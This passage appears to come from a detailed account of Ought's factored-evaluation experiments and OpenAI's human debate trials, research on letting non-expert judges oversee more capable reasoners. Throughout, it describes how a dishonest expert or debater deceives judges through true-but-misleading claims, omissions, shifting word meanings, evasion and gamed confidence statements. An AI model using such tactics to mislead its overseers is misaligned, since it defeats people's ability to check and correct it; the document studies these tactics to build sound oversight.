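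It also matters who chooses the path. Ought's rule is that the experts agree on it, but an expert who wants to win has no reason to agree to a branch on which it expects to lose. If the malicious expert chooses, it will pick a branch where its answer is true or where its lie is especially convincing. Letting each expert contest one of the other's answers would treat them equally, but it creates two branches at every level, so a game of depth 3 needs 15 judgments instead of the four on a single path. Choosing at random would take the decision away from both experts, but the full tree has 27 paths to the bottom, so one random path would usually miss a single lie. The first proofs that random choices could provide a guarantee came years later.

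An honest expert who has read a short article, as in Ought's experiments, could probably meet these demands most of the time. They are much harder to meet when the question is about physics or the argument has hundreds of steps.

### How mistakes add up

A shorter game also gives people fewer chances to make mistakes. Ought found that participants sometimes misread the question or the text and chose the wrong answer, and it concluded that no amount of skill or training would prevent this entirely. According to its design notes, the more pieces of work any system of this kind involves, the more likely one of them is to go wrong. A mistake by the person at the top spoils the result no matter how good the work below it was.

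As an illustration, suppose every judge above the bottom level asks three sub-questions and the tree has depth 3, which gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 judgments. If each judgment is wrong 5 per cent of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the verdict at the root, that verdict is right with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. For it to be right 95 per cent of the time with one judge per question, each judge could make only about one mistake in 780 judgments.

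People are unlikely to become that careful, so Ought began to look into ensembling, which means giving the same judgment to several people and merging their verdicts, in this case by a vote. With five judges, the majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

Voting reduces the error rate from one in 20 to about one in 860, and the verdict at the root is now right about 95 per cent of the time.

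| Design | Judgments | Root verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree, one judge per question | 40 | 13% |
| Full tree, majority of three | 120 | 75% |
| Full tree, majority of five | 200 | 95% |
| Single path, one judge per question | 4 | 81% |
| Single path, majority of five | 20 | 99.5% |

The single path looks excellent here only because the calculation assumes that the experts have chosen the right path and that its questions are no harder than others. A malicious expert who can influence the path will steer it towards questions that judges tend to get wrong. If judges are wrong 20 per cent of the time on those questions, they will get four in a row right only 41 per cent of the time.

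The 95 per cent figure holds only if the judges make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. All five read the same two answers, and one of the two experts who wrote them was trying to mislead. If a quotation is ironic but only the rest of the review shows it, each of the five is likely to take it literally. In Ought's 2020 experiment, judges did overlook the same gaps in the evidence.

Research on group decisions also suggests that the question can matter more than the people. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments with a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously and can revise their answers after learning what others think. Characteristics of the question mattered more than those of the participants, and a group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to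 answer it confidently and wrongly. A tricky question is different from a difficult one, which people often know is difficult. The participants influenced each other, which separate votes would prevent, but voting separately doesn't make a question less tricky, and a malicious expert has an incentive to make questions tricky.

We can add this to the example by keeping the average error rate at 5 per cent but concentrating the mistakes on a few questions. Suppose one question in 20 is a trap that each judge gets wrong 80 per cent of the time, while judges are wrong only about 1 per cent of the time on the rest. Voting makes matters worse on the traps, because a majority of five judges is wrong 94 per cent of the time. The full tree with five judges per question now gives the right verdict only 14.5 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than with one judge per question and takes five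 times as many judgments.

The small number of participants causes another problem. The unfinished tree had 22, who completed about nine assignments each. A tree with 200 judgments would also require about nine from each of them. Some would see several questions about the same review and remember what they had read. A judge who knows that an earlier expert praised the opening songs is no longer judging the new question on its own.

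Ensembling can also make the trees much larger. If the five judges of each question share one set of three sub-questions, a tree of depth 3 needs 200 judgments. If each judge instead asks three sub-questions of their own, every question leads to 15 others, and the tree needs 18,080 judgments. Sharing keeps the tree smaller, but one badly chosen set of sub-questions can then mislead all five judges.

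Ought planned to eventually automate its participants' work, which would make large trees affordable. In 2019 it tried using GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, for one part of that work, splitting up questions. One system took questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools has the latest founding date, split them up, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30 per cent of the questions in the dataset correctly. In a second task, GPT-2 had to split up numerical estimates, for example by dividing the volume of a frog by the volume of a cell to find how many cells the frog has. In 15 per cent of cases, its steps matched those that people had chosen. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising. Neither task included a malicious expert, so the results are little evidence of whether a model could judge.

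### Four strategies for questioning

A game that finishes is useful only if the judges' questions expose a wrong answer. By October, participants and researchers had written up several strategies a judge could follow on any topic. Ought thought none of them was sufficient on its own, but that each contained something worth developing.

Erol Can Akbaba's *claim validation* first splits each expert's answer into separate claims. The experts then provide evidence for every claim and argue about whose evidence is better. In *Salt Hours*, the malicious expert claims that the reviewer loves the second half and that the opening songs let the album down. Both experts accept the first claim, so the judge can concentrate on the second. The strategy protects judges from a long answer that sounds convincing as a whole but has a false claim in the middle.

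A malicious expert can respond by making no false claims. It might say that the reviewer called the opening songs bland and forgettable, that a friend mistook them for the radio, and that the album gets much better with "Ferry". Each claim passes, but the answer still gives the wrong impression because it leaves out the reviewer's change of mind. Checking claims separately cannot reveal the omission unless someone asks what is missing. Checking every claim also uses up the judge's questions. If each of the two answers contains three claims, all six questions are gone before anyone has compared the evidence.

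In *Malicious credences*, by Liam Donovan, the judge asks both experts for their credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) that each answer is the better one. The experts also have to say which aspects of the answers might be misleading and supply the evidence that would most help the judge update his or her beliefs. If the malicious expert admits that its own quotation might be misleading, the judge knows where to look. If it denies this with great confidence, it has committed itself to a claim that further questions might disprove.

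But a stated probability is also a claim by an expert who wants to win. The malicious expert can say that it is 95 per cent sure whenever the honest expert does. It can also say 70 per cent to appear more thoughtful, and warn the judge that the sentence about replaying the opening songs may be sarcastic. The judge could discourage this by scoring the probabilities. A common method is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so that a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.90 points if stated at 95 per cent and 0.36 if stated at 60 per cent. This only works if somebody knows the outcome. Experimenters who have read the review do, but nobody would in the cases for which Ought was developing the method. If the judge's final choice counts as the outcome, an expert scores best by stating the probability that it will convince the judge.

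Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge should always ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between the two answers, then carry it out. This way, the judge doesn't need to know how to divide up a topic they know nothing about. For example, an honest expert could recommend finding the last passage where the reviewer discusses the opening songs and relying on that.

The malicious expert could recommend counting the negative words that the reviewer uses about the songs. This sounds objective, and the judge could do it, but it leads to the wrong answer. Writing about iterated amplification, Vaniver warns that a worker who blindly follows any advice contained in a question creates "a tremendous security hole". In Ought's game, another judge first has to choose between the two procedures, so the judge would not follow the advice blindly. But if that other judge also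 follows the strategy, they will ask which procedure to use for choosing between procedures, and so on without end. The strategy needs an exception for procedures that a judge can compare directly, and it isn't clear what the exception should be.

Ought's design notes describe a similar arrangement called *meta-execution*. A worker passes the decision about what to do next to another group of workers, who receive the question "What action should we take?" They see the situation only through references that they can open piece by piece. This lets them make decisions that don't depend on the details without opening everything, and examine material in small parts if seeing it all at once might confuse or mislead a person. But the workers in the notes are trying to help. If half the advice comes from someone who wants the judge to fail, dividing up the decision leaves the new group with the same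 problem of whom to believe.

The last strategy is William Saunders's *factored justification*. Mati Roy developed a version of it called factored explanation. Before any questioning starts, the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format with several levels. The judges then check both arguments. Nobody can keep the game going by introducing new points, because the size of the argument tree is fixed from the start. Judges can also check different steps at the same time, without waiting for verdicts from lower levels.

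Because each judge sees only one step, the malicious expert can exploit shifts in meaning between steps. In one step, it might argue from a genuine quotation that the reviewer *found* the opening songs forgettable. In another, it might argue that if a reviewer *finds* the opening songs forgettable, those songs let the album down. A different judge could reasonably accept each step. The argument fails because the first step is about the first listen and the second is about the reviewer's settled opinion, but neither judge can see the change from "found" to "finds". A long argument has room for many such shifts. The honest expert also has to write its argument in advance, so it cannot reply to the other side unless the format allows rebuttals.

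### Why play did not produce better strategies

Ought had expected the participants to discover good strategies themselves. It set up the experiment as a game with rules and feedback, and hoped that people who wanted to win would gradually learn what to ask in each situation. Some interesting norms and tactics appeared, but by October Ought had decided that this was not the most effective way to develop strategies.

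Many of the tactics worked only for this game. For example, a player might learn to ask for the last paragraph of the review, because critics often give their overall opinion there. This would help win games about Pitchfork reviews but would be useless for a decision about eye surgery. Ought did not blame the players, who had good reasons to exploit the rules and texts they were given. But it wanted strategies that would carry over to open-ended questions, and the game did not reward players for finding them.

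Good strategies were also hard to invent, both for Ought's employees and for participants. Ought came to think that a few people needed to work on them with full concentration, rather than many people thinking about them occasionally. It also found that a background in probability and logic helped.

The unfinished trees probably made learning harder too. A judge in a game that goes on for two months gets no feedback about the result, and even when a game finishes, it is hard to tell which of its many questions decided it. Vaniver raises the same difficulty for machine learning, where training has to identify which earlier decisions led to a good outcome. A judge in Ought's game had even less information, having seen only one question in the tree.

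Ought therefore decided that its employees would design strategies for participants to carry out, choosing ones they expected to select the right answer consistently and to work beyond reading comprehension. It also stopped testing whole games at once. It planned to start with trees that had a single layer of questions, and to add layers only once it had robust guarantees for the layer it had tested.

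## January 2020: judging an argument one step at a time

In Ought's next experiment, an expert first wrote a complete argument about a text. Judges who had not read the text then each evaluated one step of the argument, without being able to ask questions. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and five colleagues. The experiment's format closely resembles factored justification, the strategy Saunders had proposed for the question game.

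### From questions to claim trees

For each trial, Ought picked a Roger Ebert film review at random. An expert read the whole review, then wrote a root claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."

The same expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a claim tree. This consists of the root claim, a few subclaims that support it, and short quotations from the review that support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the whole review, added rebuttals, which had to be quotations too. A rebuttal might show that the review does not support a subclaim, or that the first expert had taken a quotation out of context.

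If *Salt Hours*, the invented album from the question game, had been a film, a claim tree for a false claim about its review might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Rebuttal quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Root: The reviewer thinks the opening songs let the album down. | Subclaims A and B | "I have played the whole album every night since." |
| A: The reviewer finds the opening songs dull. | "on first listen I found them bland and forgettable" | "When I replayed the opening after finishing the album, she sounded like someone trying to keep her composure." |
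| B: The reviewer thinks the album improves later on. | "The album gets much better with 'Ferry'" | "The opening songs are pretty and tasteful" |

Each row is one step. The first row's judge sees the root claim, the two subclaims and the rebuttal, and says how likely the root claim is if both subclaims are true. The second row's judge sees only subclaim A and the quotations for and against it, and says how likely the subclaim is given those quotations. No judge sees the review or the other steps. Ought saw this stepwise judging as the main difference from debate.

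Because the claim is false, the person who wrote this tree has the role of the malicious expert, and the person who adds the rebuttals has the role of the honest expert. When the claim is true, the roles are reversed.

The new format solved the problem of games that never finish, because each tree has a fixed size. In the question game, a judge picked the better of two answers. In the new format, the process has to accept or reject a single claim, so it needs a standard for how convincing a step must be.

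The format is also harder for the honest expert. In the question game, Ben could ask for the last thing the reviewer wrote about the opening songs. Because a judge of subclaim A cannot ask for anything, the second expert has to guess what the judge will need and find it in the review, in a passage short enough to quote.

### The data

Ought made 51 claim trees about 51 reviews, each in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. The depth-2 version also had subclaims.

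Ought wanted at least four people to judge every step. It managed this for 49 of the trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, and based most of its analysis on those. These trees have 207 steps at depth 2, or 4.2 per tree, so a typical root claim had about three subclaims. Participants made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The average step at depth 1 or 2 had about seven judges. Judges stated their credence as a percentage and wrote an explanation, which later helped Ought work out why they had gone wrong.

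A claim counted as true or false according to the opinion of the expert who had read the review. This is less reliable than an answer key, and Ought later decided that some of the root claims were ambiguous.

### From credences to a verdict

Turning these percentages into a verdict takes two settings and a combining rule.

The first setting is a percentile, which reduces the credences for one step to a single number. If we line up the credences from lowest to highest, the 50th percentile is the one in the middle, the 25th is a quarter of the way up, and the 1st is almost the lowest. The second setting is a threshold, and a step counts as valid if its number is above it.

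The weakest-link rule then accepts the root claim only if every step is valid.

Suppose five judges assess each step of the *Salt Hours* tree and give these credences:

| Step | Credences (%) | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B → root claim | 30, 65, 80, 85, 95 | 31 | 65 | 80 |
| Quotations → A | 25, 55, 60, 80, 90 | 26 | 55 | 60 |
| Quotations → B | 55, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 56 | 70 | 80 |

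With five judges, the 1st percentile lies 4 per cent of the way from the lowest credence to the second lowest, so subclaim A's 1st percentile is 25 + 0.04 × 30 = 26.2. Subclaim A is the weakest step whichever percentile we use, and the verdict depends on whether it passes.

The value at the 25th percentile is 55 per cent, which passes a threshold of 50 per cent, so the process wrongly accepts the root claim. The value at the 50th percentile is 60 per cent, which fails a threshold of 75 per cent, so the process correctly rejects the claim. At the 1st percentile, the process rejects the claim with a threshold of 29 per cent and accepts it with one of 23 per cent. Ought used all four settings in its analysis, and the underlying judgements are the same in each.

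The weakest-link rule makes it easier to reject a false claim than to accept a true one, because the judges need to find only one bad step to reject a claim but must pass every step to accept it. If each of four good steps has a 90 per cent chance of passing, a true claim is accepted only about 66 per cent of the time. Ought tolerated this because it cared most about not accepting false claims, which makes sense for a method meant to supply rewards.

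### Results at depths 0, 1 and 2

Ought first checked whether people could guess the answers without any evidence, and found that they could not. At depth 0, the median credence was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Someone tossing a coin would get 20 or fewer right about one time in twelve, so the result is consistent with guessing. Any success at depths 1 and 2 must therefore have come from the quotations and subclaims.

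For each depth, Ought then looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the process accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
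|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The numbers for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees, and those for depth 2 only 49.

Rejecting every claim would already give an accuracy of 0.51, which makes 0.69 less impressive. The depth-2 process improved on that baseline by accepting ten true claims, but it also accepted one false claim and rejected the other 14 true ones.

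Ought chose its settings after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence from the ten-out-of-eleven result. If the settings had been fixed in advance, picking claims at random would have done this well less than one time in a hundred. But with about a hundred percentiles and a hundred thresholds, there are some 10,000 combinations to try, and a few will probably look good by luck. The depth-0 row shows how much this kind of search can inflate a result. People had no idea which claims were true, yet there was a setting at which every accepted claim was true.

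Three other settings give quite different results for the same depth-2 judgments. The numbers of accepted claims follow from the rates that Ought reports:

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

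Ought reports nine false positives (false claims accepted) for the second setting, instead of eight, when it discusses the errors. With nine, precision and accuracy would both be 0.57. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but the explanations below cover nine trees.

Ought plotted accuracy and precision for all possible settings and found only small regions where both were high, so it called the method brittle. Anyone using the method in practice would have had to pick the settings beforehand, and could easily have ended up with an accuracy of 0.55.

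The evidence that judges can detect bad steps is somewhat better than this suggests. Ought took the 25th percentile for every step and looked at the weakest step in each tree. That step's figure was below 25 per cent in nine trees for false claims, but in only one tree for a true claim. If we rejected just those ten trees, we would accept 23 of the 24 true claims and 16 of the 25 false ones. Accuracy would be 0.65, about the same as with the strict settings, but most of the errors would be accepting false claims instead of rejecting true ones. The judges had some information about which arguments were bad, but too little to avoid both kinds of error at once.

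### Disagreement among the judges

The settings matter so much because judges who read the same few lines often disagreed. Their credences for many steps were spread over much of the scale, so a small change in the percentile could change the verdict. Ought had expected only occasional mistakes, which asking several judges would smooth out.

The judges also tended to believe the claims. For most steps, their average credence was above 50 per cent, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Credences were higher for true claims than for false ones, but the gap was modest. Everyone found certain true claims obviously true, but they never all found the same false claim obviously false. The experts who wrote the false claims thought them much more obviously false than the judges did, probably because the experts had read the review.

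Judges probably lean this way because somebody had picked the quotations to support the claim. At depth 0, with no quotations, the median was exactly 50 per cent.

This lean probably explains why such a low percentile worked best. With seven or eight judges, the 1st percentile is very close to the lowest credence, so the best depth-2 setting in effect rejects an argument if even one judge gives one of its steps less than about 23 per cent. A majority vote would have accepted many of the steps that most judges wrongly believed, and Ought notes that averaging the credences would also have produced more false positives.

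The problem with a veto is that the result depends on the number of judges. The more people assess a step, the more likely one of them will misread it or be unusually sceptical. Ought had not fixed this number. Some steps had four judges and others had more, so some arguments faced more potential vetoes than others.

### Why judges accepted false claims

Because the overall figures were so sensitive, Ought also went through the individual errors, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It listed every cause that seemed to have contributed substantially, so one tree can count under several:

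| Cause | False claims accepted (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| A single step was too complex | 8 |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 |

The fourth cause means that in three cases the judges may not have been wrong at all.

One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with the quotations "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who reads only these will probably picture teenagers, but the reviewer was calling people in their twenties immature. Several remarks in the review make this clear, and one of the group is a college graduate, but Ought found it hard to condense these remarks into one short quotation.

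Ought describes this pattern with conditional probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text of the review. Then

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim is more likely than not given only the quotation, and very unlikely given the whole text. To prevent the mistake, the second expert needs a rebuttal from *t* of at most 200 characters that has the same effect as the whole text. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases, the necessary context was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no single passage would have been enough.

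Both quotations are genuine, so the rule against falsifying them does not help. Rebuttals are limited to quotations, so the honest expert can add other lines from the review but cannot explain how they fit together.

The other example is a claim that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach a worldwide audience although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims, according to which the reviewer

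1. emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history,
2. emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism,
3. describes its politically charged reception, and
4. is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Together these subclaims sound like a good case, and the judges did not notice that none of them connects the reviewer's excitement with the film's politics. The fourth subclaim is about the film, while the root claim is about its political statement. According to Ought, the reviewer was excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread.

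The second expert could see the gap but had no way to point it out, because the flaw was an omission and no sentence in the review says that the reviewer was *not* glad about the political statement. In the question game, a judge could have asked for the missing passage. The claim trees prevented endless questioning, but they also removed that option.

Here the meaning shifted from the film to its political statement within a single step, whereas the earlier worry about factored justification was that a malicious expert could hide such a shift between two steps. Each judge of that step saw the root claim and all four subclaims and still missed the shift. Splitting up an argument makes checking easier only if the pieces are simple, and many of these were not. Judges had to weigh the exact wording of a claim against several pieces of evidence and a rebuttal that might or might not be relevant.

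#### Letting the second expert make claims

Ought's main remedy was to let the second expert write rebuttals as claims, such as "The activists are adults, and one has already finished college" or "None of the subclaims says that the reviewer welcomed the political message". Each rebuttal would come with supporting quotations and could itself be rebutted.

This would probably have helped in both examples, but it would also have brought back some earlier difficulties. Judges can trust a quotation, but they would have to check a claim from the second expert, who is malicious whenever the root claim is true. Other people would then have more steps to judge, and once experts could rebut rebuttals, someone would have to decide where the exchange stops. The weakest-link rule also doesn't cover rebuttals. If judges accept a rebuttal to a rebuttal, the original step should presumably recover, so the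 combining rule has to treat steps that support a claim differently from steps that attack it.

Ought suggested addressing overly complex steps by giving the experts more practice and using smaller steps, which would make the trees larger. It had not tried any of these remedies and said it could not be confident they would work.

### Why true claims failed

At the same settings, the process rejected 12 true claims. In eight of these cases, a mistake by the expert who built the tree contributed substantially. Some subclaims were more specific than the evidence allowed, some claims were badly defined, and some trees lacked clear evidence. Under the weakest-link rule, one unnecessary detail in a subclaim can be enough to get a true claim rejected. Ought believed that having other people review the trees before judging began would fix many of these problems.

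Ought also listed five of the 12 claims as ambiguous, so some of the problem was again with the claims and not with the judging.

A more basic problem, in six trees, was that the evidence was indirect. A reviewer can make it clear that a film is good without saying so. Ought quotes a paragraph about a woman called Ruth, who deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and meets a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of the novel she is reading. A reader can't learn much about the film's quality from any single sentence, but the paragraph as a whole is plainly favourable. A critic might also spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde and never use the word.

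Ought expected larger trees to help because they would leave room to discuss such nuances. That may be right for some claims, but the warmth of the paragraph about Ruth comes from reading its details together, and adding levels might not preserve it. A subclaim such as "The reviewer describes Ruth's troubles sympathetically" still needs support from the same short quotations, and the judge who reads them still sees only a few lines.

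### What Ought thought was wrong with the experiment

The most serious weakness in this test of factored evaluation is that depth 2 did not clearly beat depth 1. At depth 1, a single judge reads a few quotations for and against a claim and decides, so success there shows only that quotations are useful. Depth 2 is the first level at which several people judge different parts of an argument and a rule combines their verdicts. It gave 34 right verdicts out of 49, compared with 33 out of 51 at depth 1, a difference that could easily be luck.

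Depth 2 also had several advantages. Ought had told the experts to write claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. The judges who assessed a root claim from its subclaims could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw 200 of each. Some of the extra characters were template text that added no information. Depth 2 used more than four times as many judgments as depth 1.

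Dividing up an evaluation may still be useful. Ought suggests that depths 1 and 2 may be too close together, and that a difference might appear only with deeper trees. The claims may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. If three subclaims and a few short quotations can establish a claim, a judge who sees only the quotations may do nearly as well. A better test would use claims that quotations alone clearly cannot settle, but the trees in this experiment were too small for such claims.

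Ought reported several other problems. It had not registered its analysis in advance. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but the set-up changed so much by the end that it no longer considered the comparison helpful. Ought also changed the judges' instructions slightly during the experiment in response to participants' feedback, though it did not think this had affected the results much.

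The experts who wrote the claims and trees were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. They may have been unconsciously biased, for instance by arguing less skilfully for false claims than for true ones. The judges might then have been detecting weak effort instead of falsehood. Ought suggested checking for this and sampling claims independently of the people who build the trees. It found the mixed results somewhat reassuring, since choosing convenient claims should have produced better ones.

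The pool of participants was small, so many people judged more than one step of the same tree and might have remembered an earlier step. Ought tried to schedule people on different trees, asked them whether they had seen related material, and discarded their judgments if they had. It also never showed anyone both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree.

Finally, Ought thought the wide disagreement among judges was a sign that the task itself was unclear. It suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Nobody can dispute whether an arithmetic step is valid, so any remaining errors would have to come from the judges or from the method for combining their verdicts.

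### The deeper trees that never came

Ought planned to show that accuracy rises with depth, to use trees of depth 5, and to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. It eventually wanted people who knew nothing about a field to spot-check complex arguments by experts in that field.

Trees of depth 5 would have required many more judgments and far more reliable judges. If each claim had about 3.2 subclaims, the average in the 2020 trees, a depth-5 tree would have around 150 steps. At 7.5 judgments per step, one tree would require more than 1,100 judgments, and 49 trees would require about twenty times as many as Ought had collected in total. Under the weakest-link rule, a true claim with 150 good steps would survive only about 22 per cent of the time, even if each step had a 99 per cent chance of passing.

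In October 2020, Ought wrote that it had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the report appeared, and had since built Elicit, a tool for making forecasts. It does not seem to have stopped for lack of money, since it announced $3.8 million in new donations between the report and the October post, including $900,000 from Paul Christiano. Ought's list of posts includes no later claim-tree experiment.

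Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) says that good reasoning can become abundant only through automation, because human work is too expensive. Ought expected that, to exceed human performance, developers would have to combine existing training methods with "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate". So nine months after the report, it still regarded factored evaluation as unproven. But it still hoped that users of Elicit would one day check individual parts of the system's reasoning even if they could not evaluate the whole, and it later pursued this with language models.

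At a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition apart from the work on Elicit. Ought's chief operating officer Jungwon Byun, who posts as jungofthewon, was not sure but had heard of new researchers interested in it. Stuhlmüller named a few people who wanted to work on it, including Sam Bowman at New York University and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. He also wondered how far the disappointing results of some debate experiments were inherent in supervision by people who see little context, and how far they came from design choices. The same question applies to the claim trees. The 200-character limit and the ban on explanations in rebuttals were design choices, but some meaning is spread across a whole review.

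Evans (2020) announced the report on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In about 2023, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to AI alignment discussions there, asked in a comment whether this had been Ought's final update on the subject. He found the experiments not very conclusive and noted that the promised follow-up experiments had never appeared. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods based on factored cognition. His is the only comment on the post, and nobody has replied.

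## 2020 to 2022: following a single disagreement, and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the second half of 2019, while Ought was finishing its claim-tree experiment, a team at OpenAI was testing debate with human participants. The projects had the same aim and shared some people. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate in 2018, were on the OpenAI team with Elizabeth Barnes and Long Ouyang. William Saunders, first author of Ought's report on claim trees, later built the software for the OpenAI debates.

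### Physics problems

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a set-up close to Ought's, in which a judge has to tell an honest debater from a dishonest one. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading the debate for at most ten minutes.

The team had tried questions about texts, like Ought's, but settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. These need little mathematics, but most people get them wrong. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts? It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside exactly as much water as it turns into, and the bubble makes almost no difference. The judge is unfamiliar with the concepts in these problems, and no hidden text contains the answers.

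The debaters also had to understand why their answer was right. The team dropped a question about slinkies because the debaters knew from videos what happens but couldn't find a convincing explanation.

Judges recruited from Mechanical Turk rushed through the debates, and those from Positly, another crowd work service, were often inattentive. By 2020, the team accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The judges were therefore careful readers who could not solve the problems themselves.

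### How the dishonest debater got away

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Judges could not reliably pick the right answer, even when they were clever and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on a debate.

The dishonest debater often won by evasion. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice were denser in some places than in others. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and added its own question. The judge soon lost track of which points each side had answered.

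A dishonest debater who set out the problem first had another advantage. It could break the problem down in a misleading way, then make claims that were all true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater then had to attack its opponent's account instead of giving its own.

The team responded by replacing free text with fixed rounds, in which both debaters write at the same time and have to make a positive case.

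### Following one disagreement down

The basic idea of recursive debate is that one side splits its claim into parts and the other picks a part to contest. That part becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until the dispute is about something small. In the version that Barnes and colleagues used, both sides do this at once:

1. A round starts with a claim by one debater and an objection to it by the other.
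2. Each debater supports its position with two to four smaller claims. The whole argument has to fit into 250 characters.
3. Each debater may object to any of the other's claims, or to the way they fit together.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. Conceded objections become part of the argument.
5. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
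6. The debate stops when it reaches a depth limit or nobody is challenging any objections. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To reach nine, it has to claim five primes up to 10 and four between 10 and 20. The second number is right, so the honest debater objects to the first. In the next round, the dishonest debater needs three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. This time the second number is wrong, and the honest debater objects that there is only one prime between 5 and 10. The judge now only has to count the primes in that short range.

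The rules don't specify which objection to follow when several are challenged, so the team conservatively let the dishonest debater choose. The honest debater therefore has to be able to win on every objection it challenges, because its opponent will pick the one where the honest debater looks weakest. In Ought's Most Interesting Branch, by contrast, the experts had to agree on a path, which a losing expert had no reason to do.

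| | Ought's question game | Recursive debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who breaks the question down | The judges, by asking sub-questions | The debaters, each for its own argument |
| Who picks the part to examine | The judge of the question above | A debater, from the objections still in dispute |
| What a judge sees | One question, two answers, and the verdicts on any sub-questions | The last round, with the earlier rounds as context |
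| Judgments at depth 3, with three parts per claim | 40 | 1 |

Recursive debate needs so few judgments because the judge trusts everything the debaters do not dispute. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater never lies and that anything both debaters agree on is true. During training, both debaters may lie, which could make these assumptions false. The team argued that this would not change the best strategy, as long as judges prefer a completely honest debater to any dishonest one.

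The job of breaking down the problem also moves from the judges to the debaters. A judge with no idea how to approach a physics problem no longer has to think of a useful question, which Ought's participants had struggled to do. But the debaters now have to know where the other side's argument goes wrong.

### Cross-examination

The new rounds made evasion harder, but the dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous words. In the primes example, it could defend "two primes between 5 and 10" by naming 5 and 7. This counts 5 twice, because 5 is already one of the three primes up to 5.

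A debate about the iceberg had the same problem. The dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill, because the air no longer takes up room below the surface. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater attacked by switching to the meaning that made that step true.

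The honest debater could explain the switch, but this was hard to do in 250 characters and did not reliably convince judges. Factored justification had the same weakness.

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no information about what happened after the statement and so can't adjust its answer to the opponent's attack. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

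In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a saved copy whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says the word covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If the copy says it also covers the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge both. A copy could refuse to answer, and the team hoped that quoting the refusal would be enough.

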